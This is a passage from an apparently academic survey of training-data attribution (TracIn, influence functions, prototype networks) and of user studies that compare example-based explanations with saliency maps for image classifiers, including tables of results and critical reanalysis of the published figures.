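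$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(w_i, z) \cdot \nabla L(w_i, z')$$

Here $w_i$ denotes the weights at checkpoint $i$, and $\eta_i$ is the step size. Suppose the two images have gradients (1, 2) and (2, 1) at the first checkpoint. Their dot product is 4, so with a step size of 0.1 this checkpoint adds 0.4 to the total. If the dot product at the second checkpoint is −1 and the step size is the same, the total falls to 0.3. It is still positive, so the training image helped overall.

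TracIn and influence functions treat duplicates differently. If the training set has two copies of a lorikeet photograph, deleting only one changes almost nothing, so influence functions, which estimate the effect of deletion, give each copy a score near zero. TracIn credits both copies. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is for a user who wants to know what the network learned from, but the near-zero score is the right one for a user deciding whether to delete a photograph.

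The choice of checkpoints also affects the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only some of them may make the estimate less accurate. When Garima and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 for wrong labels, they found more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one.

Gradient cosine is simpler still. It uses only the final weights and takes the cosine of the angle between the training and test gradients, so their size doesn't matter. Hanawa and colleagues found that ignoring size makes a large difference. On CIFAR-10, influence functions and the plain dot product of gradients kept returning the same few images with enormous gradients, whatever the test image was. Candidate C had the highest dot product for the same reason.

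They compared the measures with two tests. The first checks whether the top-ranked training example has the class that the model predicted. For the second, they merged the original classes at random into two groups, trained a model to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the test example. These are average success rates over image, text and tabular data:

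| Measure | Same class | Same original class within a group |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine on this basis, but the first test favours it because the loss, unlike activations, depends on the training label. They show that, for a linear classifier, gradient cosine is the cosine similarity of the inputs multiplied by that of the prediction errors. Suppose the network gives a test image probabilities of 0.7 for lorikeet, 0.2 for bee eater and 0.1 for parrot. Its errors relative to the predicted label are (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training photograph with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and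 0.1 has errors of (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) if it is labelled "lorikeet" and (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) if it is labelled "bee eater". Changing only the photograph's label from "lorikeet" to "bee eater" therefore changes the error cosine from 0.996 to −0.89.

These two tests measure whether an explanation seems plausible to users, and a plausible explanation can hide a problem. If an image is classified as a lorikeet but the nearest image is of a bee eater, showing the bee eater would usefully warn the user, but the first test counts it as a failure.

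### How reliable influence estimates are

The formula for influence functions assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but neither is true of a deep network. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) adds that a deep network's Hessian usually has no inverse, because some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. Koh and Liang add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible.

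They checked their estimates on a convolutional network with only 2,616 weights by removing training images and retraining. Among the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. However, they restarted training from the existing weights each time, which excluded the variation between runs that start from different random weights. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports fairly accurate estimates for small networks, frequent errors for very deep ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise estimates at ImageNet scale. The reason is still in dispute. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues consider it unclear and re-examine the procedures for validating the estimates.

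Some of the instability would remain even with a perfect formula, because training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue for predicting how removing an image changes the whole range of networks that training might produce. In a small regression task, removing one training example shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs, so an ordinary influence ranking would have placed that example too low.

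The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run, even when the loss has many low points. This may help explain why they sometimes work for deep networks.

*MathaMAGICal* (2026) calculates the influence of training examples exactly for a single training run of a model that learns arithmetic, and warns that the resulting ranking may not hold for a different random start. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) reports that small changes in the data can also reorder the ranking. If a hospital retrains its classifier every month, the X-rays ranked most influential might therefore change each time, even if the diagnoses stay the same.

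Influence methods also disagree because they measure different things. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, showed this with a simple clothing-image classifier, for which they could calculate these quantities accurately. They ranked training images by the effect of one extra training step on each, then by the effect of giving each slightly more weight and finding the new optimum. The two rankings were almost unrelated.

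They also gave a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and searched for the ones that most harmed predictions on 5,000 correctly labelled images. They measured harm either by the loss or by the score of the correct class. The table gives the AUC for ranking wrong labels above correct ones, where guessing scores about 0.5:

| Method | Harm measured by loss | Harm measured by class score |
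|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.653 | 0.598 |
| TracIn | 0.501 | 0.716 |
| Influence functions | 0.759 | 0.642 |

TracIn did no better than guessing when it used the loss, but did well when it used the class score. Influence functions did better with the loss. Similarity of activations scored 0.532, which is unsurprising because the method ignores labels.

When Li and colleagues removed the 10% of images that TracIn ranked as most harmful by class score and retrained the network, its accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points. Ranking by loss instead raised it by 1.06 points, and removing images chosen by similarity lowered it. These results are good evidence that influence scores can find harmful training data, but weaker evidence that the top three images explain a particular prediction, because the scores measured harm to 5,000 images together.

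### Classifiers that compare patches

Nearest-neighbour and influence methods choose their images after the classifier has made its prediction. In a prototype network, the comparison with training images is part of the prediction. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019), works as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn the input into a grid, with a list of activations for each region of the image.
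2. The network compares every region with a set of stored prototypes, each belonging to a class.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the best-matching region.
4. It multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get the class scores.

During training, the software replaces each prototype with the activations of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so it can show that patch to the user. If an input matches two lorikeet patches with similarities of 3 and 2, and both have a weight of 1, they add 5 to the lorikeet score. The explanation might show the breast of the bird in the input beside the breast of a training lorikeet, with the 3 points from that match.

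Prototype networks have a stronger claim to faithfulness because changing a patch's similarity to a prototype would change the class score. But the explanation doesn't show why the network scored two patches as similar. The match might depend on colour, texture or brightness, or on pixels outside the displayed patch, as with the cells of a Grad-CAM map.

A close match in feature space may also look wrong to a person, because having similar activations doesn't guarantee that two patches look alike. Koh and Liang showed that photographs that look identical can be far apart in feature space. They made changes to training photographs that nobody could see. Measured in pixels, the changes were less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in Inception's feature space they were about as large as that average distance. Their experiment used an ordinary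 network, so it doesn't show how often a prototype network produces puzzling matches.

ProtoPNet also cannot explain an existing classifier. Its users have to train a new network and accept that network's accuracy. Methods that retrain a network to get cleaner saliency maps have a similar limitation.

### What example-based explanations need

A gradient-based saliency map needs only the network and the input. Example-based explanations also need training images, which the person using the classifier may not have. TracIn also needs checkpoints saved during training, so if the developers kept only the final weights, using it requires retraining the network.

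Storage depends heavily on what the software keeps. At four bytes per number, the approximate requirements for 1.2 million training images and a ResNet50 are:

| Stored for each image | Numbers per image | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 2,048 | 10 GB |
| Last convolutional layer, 7 × 7 grid | 100,352 | 480 GB |
| Gradient of every weight | about 25 million | 120 TB |

The last figure is for one checkpoint. Researchers often reduce the computation by using only the last layer's gradients, as Garima and colleagues did for CIFAR-10, or by compressing the gradients. TRAK compresses them with random projections and, as *MAGIC* (2025) describes, also replaces the network with a simpler one whose influence is easy to calculate. Both shortcuts can miss influence that passes through the parts they leave out.

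Privacy is a harder problem in medicine. A nearest-neighbour explanation of one patient's X-ray shows the X-rays of other patients, who may not have agreed to this. Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest anonymising the examples with methods such as differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about an individual. They acknowledge that this may make the explanations worse, but did not measure by how much. Prototype networks have a similar problem because they display patches of training images.

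Finally, the examples are limited by the collection they come from. A nearest-neighbour search always returns something, even if the closest image is very far away. If the training set contains no bee eaters, a search on a photograph of one will return other birds, and users may not realise that the classifier was never trained on this species. Displaying the distances would help users who know what a normal distance is.

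Influence scores can sometimes reveal gaps in the training data. Koh and Liang trained a model on hospital records to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted. They left only four young children in the training data, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model then made wrong predictions for many other children. For one of these predictions, each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient, a clear sign that the prediction depended on very few cases.

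## Which explanation people prefer

The main evidence that people without a background in machine learning prefer examples to saliency maps is a survey that Jeyakumar and colleagues published in 2020. They ran it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, and collected 4,970 usable responses from 455 people. They found no ready-made software for showing examples, so they wrote their own, called ExMatchina.

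Each question showed an input, the classifier's prediction and explanations from two randomly selected methods. Participants picked the one they thought explained the prediction better. The researchers ran separate surveys for photographs, tweets, recordings of spoken words and heartbeat traces. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, and each person compared 15 pairs of explanations. The researchers dropped anyone who answered implausibly fast or failed a fifth of the check questions, most of which asked whether the participant agreed with the prediction.

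The image survey compared examples, saliency maps and Grad-CAM++ with three other methods that mark the input:

- LIME alters parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results.
- Anchor looks for parts of the input that are enough to keep the prediction the same.
- SHAP estimates how much each feature contributes, using the same kind of averaging over orders as the Shapley-Shubik method.

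The table gives the share of questions in which people chose each method when it was one of the two options, with 95% confidence intervals. A dash means the researchers did not use the method on that kind of data.

| Method | Photographs | Heartbeats | Spoken words | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples (ExMatchina) | 89.6 ± 2.6% | 84.8 ± 2.5% | 70.9 ± 4.7% | 43.7 ± 3.9% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 ± 4.5% | 42.0 ± 3.5% | 48.1 ± 5.3% | – |
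| LIME | 47.7 ± 4.5% | – | – | 70.4 ± 3.6% |
| Saliency maps | 39.4 ± 4.3% | 40.4 ± 3.5% | 46.1 ± 5.1% | – |
| Anchor | 38.9 ± 4.3% | – | – | 25.8 ± 3.5% |
| SHAP | 33.7 ± 4.3% | 32.8 ± 3.3% | 34.7 ± 4.8% | 59.9 ± 3.8% |

Examples won easily everywhere except on tweets, where LIME came first and examples came third of four.

### What the 89.6% means

The 89.6% preference for examples in the first column pools the results against all five other methods. The paper gives no separate result for each pair, so we can't tell from it what share of people preferred examples to saliency maps alone.

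The pooled figure does set a lower limit. Each method met every other equally often, so the win rates of examples against the five opponents add up to 5 × 89.6, or 448. Even if examples won every single time against four of them, the rate against the fifth would be

$$5 \times 89.6 - 4 \times 100 = 48$$

So the published number shows only that examples won at least 48% of the time against saliency maps, roughly a tie. A figure that low is very unlikely, because it would mean that nobody ever chose Grad-CAM++ over examples, while about half chose saliency maps, which were less popular overall. The true figure is probably much closer to 90%, but the table doesn't report it. For heartbeats, examples had only three opponents, and the same calculation gives at least 54%, a narrow majority.

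Pooling also understates how well saliency maps did against the other methods that mark the input, because a fifth of their contests were against examples. If examples won 89.6% of the time against every opponent, saliency maps won about 47% of their contests with the other four methods, and Grad-CAM++ won about 61% of its. On that assumption, saliency maps were only slightly less popular than the average method that marks the input.

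### Which saliency maps people saw

The photographs in CIFAR-10 show easily recognised objects, such as ships and airplanes, and are so small that a saliency map can highlight few telling details. The results might be different for large photographs of dog breeds.

It is also unclear what kind of saliency map the participants judged. Jeyakumar and colleagues describe saliency maps as the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, which is the plain gradient map. But they also say that saliency maps, Grad-CAM++ and ExMatchina all require choosing a layer, and that they used the last convolutional layer for all three to make the comparison fair. A plain gradient map does not require choosing a layer. If the backward pass stopped at the last convolutional layer, the maps were coarse, like those of Grad-CAM. If it started there, they showed what activates that layer rather than what raises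 the class score. Either way, the 39.4% is not a result for the plain gradient map.

The survey did not include SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation. For photographs, however, the researchers ran SHAP with a program called GradientExplainer, which computes expected gradients, a method related to Integrated Gradients. That method came last. This is hardly a fair test of sharper maps in general, but it gives no reason to think that a more elaborate gradient method would have beaten the examples.

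### Choosing between two explanations and rating one

More recent evidence suggests that users may not care much which saliency map they get. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) gave each of 166 people maps from just one of three methods, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. The researchers chose graduates in information or communication technology because the task required some understanding of saliency maps.

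Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would prefer guided backpropagation, because they thought human perception favours edges over surfaces. They found no difference between the three methods in how satisfied people were or how much they trusted the classifier, but Grad-CAM helped people understand the classifier best. The study had slightly fewer participants than the planned 174, which would have been enough to detect a small to medium effect, so it could have missed a slight preference.

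This seems to conflict with the finding by Bhusal and colleagues that students preferred cleaner maps. One likely reason is that those students saw the maps side by side, which makes a speckled map look worse than it would to someone who had never seen a clean one. The students also compared maps from differently trained networks, not from different methods.

The Mechanical Turk participants compared explanations side by side too, and had to pick one even if they thought both were useless. The 89.6% therefore measures how consistently people chose examples, not how good they thought the examples were. If everyone found examples very slightly better than heatmaps, examples would win 100% of the time.

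### Why people might choose examples

Jeyakumar and colleagues think people choose explanations that match their own idea of a good reason. A heatmap for a photograph of an airplane might highlight the sky, but most people would say the airplane itself is the reason for the label. The nearest training images usually showed the predicted class, often in a similar position and at a similar size, and the researchers rarely found bad matches.

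However, the classifier may really have relied on the sky. In that case the heatmap is faithful, even though people prefer the examples. The examples would probably be other airplanes against a similar sky, because those images have similar activations. They would look sensible, and the user would not realize that anything was wrong.

People may simply like seeing a good picture of the right object. A program that ignored the network's activations and showed three random ships whenever the label was "ship" probably would not do badly in such a survey, at least when the label was correct, but the study did not include this kind of control. Most of the labels probably were correct, since the image classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 87.8%. Participants also faced no penalty for choosing a persuasive explanation of a wrong label.

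The result for tweets fits this account, because people stopped preferring examples when the examples no longer looked relevant. The task was to tell whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the nearest training tweets could seem unrelated to the input. LIME coloured individual words by sentiment, and the colours mostly matched what people would expect, although it sometimes gave a sentiment to neutral words such as "at" or "with".

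Jeyakumar and colleagues warn against concluding that any of the methods is inherently superior, and describe their results as showing what appeals to laypeople. In *Understanding Explanation by Examples*, Jeyakumar, Quan and colleagues (2020) report the same preferences and add that, in an initial investigation, examples were good at detecting adversarial inputs. That would be a real advantage, separate from preference, but Nguyen and colleagues found that examples tended to make users accept wrong labels for adversarial images of dogs.

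### What bird-watchers wanted

People who care about the task can be harder to please. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) describes what 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds, thought of four mock-ups of explanations:

- a heatmap over the user's photograph
- photographs of similar birds
- a list of concepts, such as "long beak", with a number for each
- prototypes, which draw boxes around parts of the bird and show the matching parts in other photographs

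Fourteen of the 20 participants chose prototypes as their favourite explanation. Opinions of heatmaps were the most mixed. Some participants found them intuitive, but ten criticised them as too coarse or uninformative, and "It's just highlighting the bird" was a common remark. Users who know birds want the map to highlight the mark that separates two species. One participant noticed that the heatmap for a marsh wren did not highlight the features that distinguish the bird from other wrens, such as its white eyebrow, and thought this explained the app's mistake.

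Examples did not do much better. The participants agreed that the examples were easy to understand, but eight found them uninformative, mostly because similar photographs don't show which features the app used. Two participants preferred the photographs that Merlin already displays for each species, because these are of higher quality. Those photographs are the same whatever picture the user submits, so they explain nothing about the classifier. This is some evidence that people judge examples as pictures and not as explanations.

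These users were less keen on examples than the Mechanical Turk participants, partly because small details matter for telling two wrens apart but not for telling a ship from an airplane. Another reason is that the bird-watchers could choose prototypes, which combine a marked region with an example and which the Mechanical Turk survey did not offer. The exact count deserves little weight because only 20 people took part and they were reacting to mock-ups. A real prototype network might match parts that look nothing alike, and users would probably like its explanations less.

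*EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-experts, identifies the same weakness in examples. Similar examples are easy to understand but, according to the framework, do not highlight the features that users need to compare, so it recommends letting users compare examples feature by feature. The main risk it identifies in feature attribution, the category that includes saliency maps, is that users may see causes where there are none and find confirmation of what they already believe.

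Several Merlin users also found the prototype mock-up cluttered, and one suggested showing a single match at a time. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) tested whether interactive controls help with problems like this, using heatmaps, concepts and prototypes in a bird identification task with 24 participants. Interactivity helped people reach relevant information quickly and gave them more control over what they saw, but it also introduced new difficulties. The study recommends choosing the default view carefully and limiting what the controls can produce. It mainly studied interactivity, so it doesn't settle which kind of explanation people like best.

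### When a popular explanation makes the classifier look better

Example-based explanations can improve people's opinion of a system without improving the system itself. *EUCA* describes a study by Cai and colleagues in which 1,150 people used an online platform where an AI guesses what they are drawing. Those who saw similar drawings as an explanation felt they understood the AI better and thought it was more capable.

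People do not always prefer examples, though. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) cites *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). Participants in the 2023 study often said that feature-based explanations were easier to use and interpret, even though the participants were more accurate with examples. The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had a similar result.

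Casolin and colleagues gave 274 people advice from an AI, accompanied by feature-based explanations, examples, both or neither. Explanations that included examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on the AI when it was wrong.

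## Which explanation helps people judge a prediction

People can like an explanation that does not help them notice a wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues made the most direct comparison of heatmaps and examples on this point by having users accept or reject a ResNet-34 classifier's labels. On ImageNet, users who saw nearest neighbours did best. On dog breeds, they did worse than users who saw no explanation, although the result is different for the mix of dog photographs that a classifier would receive in practice.

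### Accepting or rejecting a label

The main study had 320 lay users, 161 for ImageNet and 159 for Stanford Dogs. Each user saw only one kind of explanation, and each kind had at least 30 users per dataset. After five practice questions with feedback, users judged 40 labels. Ten of these were attention checks, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed even one on ImageNet or more than two on Stanford Dogs.

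For each dataset, the test set had 150 ordinary photographs with correct labels, 150 with wrong labels, and 150 adversarial photographs, also with wrong labels. One group saw only the label and its confidence score. The other four also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for a fixed share of the pixels that gives the class the highest confidence), the heatmap from software blind to the classifier, or 3-NN. The table shows the average accuracy per user:

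| Explanation | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap blind to the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| 3-NN | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, 3-NN was significantly better than Grad-CAM and the blind heatmap (p below 0.035), and the three heatmaps did not differ significantly from one another. Nguyen and colleagues did not report a significant advantage for 3-NN over the confidence score alone, although the averages differ by 3.6 points. On dog images, 3-NN and Extremal Perturbation were significantly worse than both the confidence score alone and the blind heatmap (p below 0.024). No other difference on dog images was significant.

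Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, a user who rejected everything would have scored about 67%. Every group beat that on ImageNet, but none did on dogs.

### Why the nearest dogs both helped and hurt

Nguyen and colleagues sorted the ordinary photographs into six equal bins. "Easy" photographs had a correct label with high confidence or a wrong label with low confidence, and "hard" ones were the reverse. In "medium" photographs the confidence was between 0.4 and 0.6. These are the accuracies for dogs:

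| Dog photographs | Confidence only | Grad-CAM | 3-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, label correct | 86.67% | 90.29% | 97.46% |
| Easy, label wrong | 66.96% | 63.11% | 56.00% |
| Medium, label correct | 74.07% | 84.04% | 76.92% |
| Medium, label wrong | 32.77% | 34.62% | 24.55% |
| Hard, label correct | 64.41% | 59.41% | 60.42% |
| Hard, label wrong | 25.86% | 19.59% | 18.75% |

Seeing the three nearest neighbours (3-NN) made users more willing to accept a label, right or wrong. When the classifier was right and confident, almost everyone agreed with it. When it was wrong, 3-NN users caught fewer mistakes in all three bins than users who saw no explanation. 3-NN retrieves pictures of the dogs of the predicted breed that most resemble the input, so a wrong label comes with the most persuasive pictures available. Users who said they already knew the breed did no better with 3-NN than those who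 didn't.

To estimate accuracy in ordinary use, the researchers weighted each bin by how often such photographs occur:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_b r_b\, a_b$$

where $r_b$ is the share of photographs that fall in bin $b$ and $a_b$ is the users' accuracy in that bin. Dogs with a correct label and high confidence make up 70.93% of the real distribution but only a ninth of the test set. With these weights, 3-NN users reach 82.88% and users with only the confidence score reach 76.45%, a difference of 6.4 points. The easy, correctly labelled dogs alone contribute 0.7093 × 10.79, or about 7.7 points. In the other five bins together, 3-NN therefore cost users a little over a point. It came first on natural dogs because it reassured people about labels that were usually right.

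Nguyen and colleagues also report that 3-NN users beat the classifier working alone, which scored 81.14% by accepting every label with a confidence of at least 0.5. But the classifier's score covers all the photographs, while the users' score covers only the six bins, which leave out the roughly one-fifth with confidence between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. Within the bins, the classifier's rule is right about every easy photograph and wrong about every hard one, and the published tables imply that it is right about some 54% of the medium ones. That gives the classifier roughly 85% overall, slightly better than the 3-NN users.

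The same correction raises the classifier's score on ImageNet from 80.79% to about 85%, roughly equal to the 84.79% for users who saw only the confidence score. It also reduces the heatmap users' lead over the classifier from 6–8 points to perhaps 2–4.

On ImageNet, the neighbours helped users reject wrong labels as well as accept correct ones. Users with 3-NN rejected 88.60% of the easy wrong labels, compared with 78.64% for the confidence score alone and 77.57% for Grad-CAM. Most ImageNet classes look different enough from one another that even the closest match from the wrong class can reveal the mistake, as in the lorikeet example. The neighbours helped users accept correct labels when the photograph was unusual. For example, when other animals or objects partly hid a pack of African hunting dogs, clear close-ups of the species helped users recognise it.

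Grad-CAM users, not 3-NN users, did best on the medium ImageNet photographs. Nguyen and colleagues found that about 63% of the medium photographs that 3-NN users got wrong had debatable ImageNet labels, so some of those answers may not have been wrong.

### What the experiment compared

The main experiment did not test pixel-gradient maps. Nguyen and colleagues tried the plain gradient map, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped all three because the maps were too noisy to help users. Such maps would probably have done no better than Grad-CAM, but this is untested. The main experiment also did not include SmoothGrad or any other sharpened map, so it can't show whether sharpening would have made the gradients useful.

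The other groups had also seen examples. Before every question, each user saw a short definition of the predicted class and three training images of it, chosen at random from those the classifier had labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.9. A user with a heatmap of the bee eater, for instance, had just seen three images of lorikeets, the predicted class. So the experiment compares heatmaps with no heatmap, but it compares nearest examples only with random ones, not with no examples.

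This probably makes the benefit of examples look smaller than it is, since the comparison group already knew what a lorikeet looks like. It also means that simply showing the class cannot explain 3-NN's lead on ImageNet. The nearest images may have helped because they showed a similar pose or scene, or because users could compare them with the input on the same screen.

### Experts, and scores that do not predict accuracy

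Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who used 3-NN averaged 76.67%, and the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%. The gap is large but uncertain, because so few people took part. The researchers also recruited people familiar with nearest neighbours for the 3-NN group and people familiar with heatmaps for the Grad-CAM group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Compared with lay users given the same type of explanation, the experts scored about the same with 3-NN and lower with Grad-CAM.

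Researchers often rank heatmaps by how well they locate the object. Nguyen and colleagues used three such measures to check whether people made more correct decisions with higher-scoring heatmaps. In the pointing game, a heatmap is correct if its brightest point falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Intersection over union is the area that the heatmap and the box share, divided by their combined area. For the localisation score, a heatmap is correct if a box drawn around its bright region has an intersection over union above 0.5 with the human box.

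For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with human accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The test used only correctly classified photographs, because the human boxes mark the true object, so it doesn't show how the scores relate to people's ability to catch mistakes. There is little reason to expect a stronger relation for mistakes, since a heatmap that covers the whole bird fits the box perfectly but gives people no reason to doubt the label.

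### Predicting the classifier's answer

Two other experiments withheld the classifier's answer and asked people to predict it. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether adding heatmaps to examples helps. They showed 64 people with a technical background 14 photographs and asked whether a network would detect the cat or horse in each. Beside each photograph were 12 similar training images, selected by distance in feature space. The network had classified six of these correctly, missed the animal in three, and wrongly detected one in the other three.

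Half the participants also saw a heatmap for each training image, but never for the photograph they were asked about. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, not the plain gradient. Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, and those without predicted 55.1% (p = 0.045). The gain is less than one photograph in 14, and the p-value is only just below the usual limit of 0.05.

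Across all conditions, people predicted 79.4% of the correct detections but only 46.9% of the false detections and 36.7% of the misses. They expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 42.9% of the photographs. The heatmaps also led people to notice more of the features that a heatmap can highlight, such as ears and legs, which made up 83.9% of the features they mentioned with heatmaps and 54.6% without. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that this may draw attention away from properties such as contrast or lighting, which can affect the network but are not tied to a particular part of the image.

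Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) compared heatmaps and examples directly in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* and found that heatmaps helped participants more. They assigned 160 people to four equal groups, which saw heatmaps, examples, both or neither. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels a ResNet-50 had given it. When the network was wrong, one option was its label and the other was the true one. Some of the photographs were natural adversarial images, which are unaltered pictures that classifiers misclassify with high confidence.

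The researchers fitted a logistic model to the answers. Its coefficients convert into these approximate chances of a correct prediction, for an average participant and category:

| | Adversarial photograph, network wrong | Ordinary photograph, network wrong | Ordinary photograph, network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Heatmaps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
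| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the network would label an image as they would. Both kinds of explanation weakened this assumption, so people became better at predicting the network's wrong labels but worse at predicting its correct ones. Examples reduced accuracy on correct labels more than heatmaps did and improved it less on wrong ones. Folke and colleagues describe the gain from heatmaps on adversarial photographs as about four times that from examples, although the coefficients imply a little more than twice. Even with heatmaps, people predicted the network's mistakes no better than chance.

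Several differences could explain why heatmaps won here and 3-NN won on ImageNet. Participants could usually recognise the object themselves, so a heatmap on a strange part of the picture was a useful hint that the network was wrong. Instead of nearest neighbours, the software chose two photographs from each of the two categories so that a simulated learner, trained on those four, would give the network's label a probability above 0.8. A person may not learn the same thing from those photographs as the simulated learner. To make the heatmaps, the software didn't use gradients but covered each photograph with 1,000 smooth random masks and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high.

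Predicting a classifier's answer is also a different skill from judging whether the answer is right. The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues showed that preferences can reverse between the two tasks, and performance may too.

### Choosing among four explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, with two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so its heatmap shows the numbers that make up its score. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The researchers ran 19 small studies, each with 50 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The main comparison used photographs of birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

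In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible predictions and tried to pick the correct prediction, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Birds | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed correct predictions | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
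| Believed wrong predictions | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct one of four, classifier right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct one of four, classifier wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

Grad-CAM users believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones when they saw one explanation at a time. When they saw four side by side, they did best of all if the classifier was right, but little better than guessing if it was wrong. A likely reason is that they could often tell which class the classifier favoured and assumed that class was correct. When asked which class it had predicted, they were right 69.2% of the time if its prediction was correct and 53.6% of the time if it was not.

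Kim and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias caused by the explanations. People often believed wrong predictions, but the study doesn't show that the explanations made them more likely to, because it had no group without explanations. With the names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. Like Nguyen and colleagues, the researchers found almost no correlation between how well a Grad-CAM heatmap located the object and how much people believed the prediction.

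The prototype results are also harder to compare than they appear in the table. Participants in the ProtoTree study made only the last two decisions in the tree, because the whole tree had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE, unlike the networks themselves, splits the prototypes by class and hides their activation values. It also objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings, which are known to be unreliable. But a better questionnaire would not fix the mismatch between the networks' similarity scores and human judgment. People's ratings of how similar two patches looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores and no significant relation to ProtoPNet's.

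### Nearest neighbours with matched regions

A plain nearest-neighbour display leaves users to find the resemblance themselves. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested whether it helps to mark the matching parts. Their two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, differ in how they match patches but share these steps:

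1. Find the 50 training images closest to the input in feature space.
2. Divide the images into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and match patches in the input with patches in each training image.
3. Rank the 50 images again, using only the five most important matching pairs.
4. Predict the most common class among the top 20.

The explanation shows up to five images of the predicted class, with boxes around the five matched patches. These patch comparisons decide the label, whereas the 3-NN search in the 2021 study did not. The researchers also built an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, kNN, which takes a vote among the 20 closest images without comparing patches.

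About 60 lay users per method accepted or rejected labels for ImageNet photographs and birds, half of them wrong. Two of the groups saw the images from EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr with the boxes hidden:

| | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 81.56% | 65.50% |
| kNN | 75.76% | 64.75% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.72% | 64.12% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 78.87% | 67.64% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.56% | 65.72% |
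| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 77.23% | 69.72% |

On ImageNet, users without an explanation did best, which seems to contradict the 2021 result. But each group judged a different classifier with different mistakes, and ResNet-50's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The confidence scores also measured different things: a class probability for ResNet-50, and the share of the 20 nearest images in the predicted class for the others.

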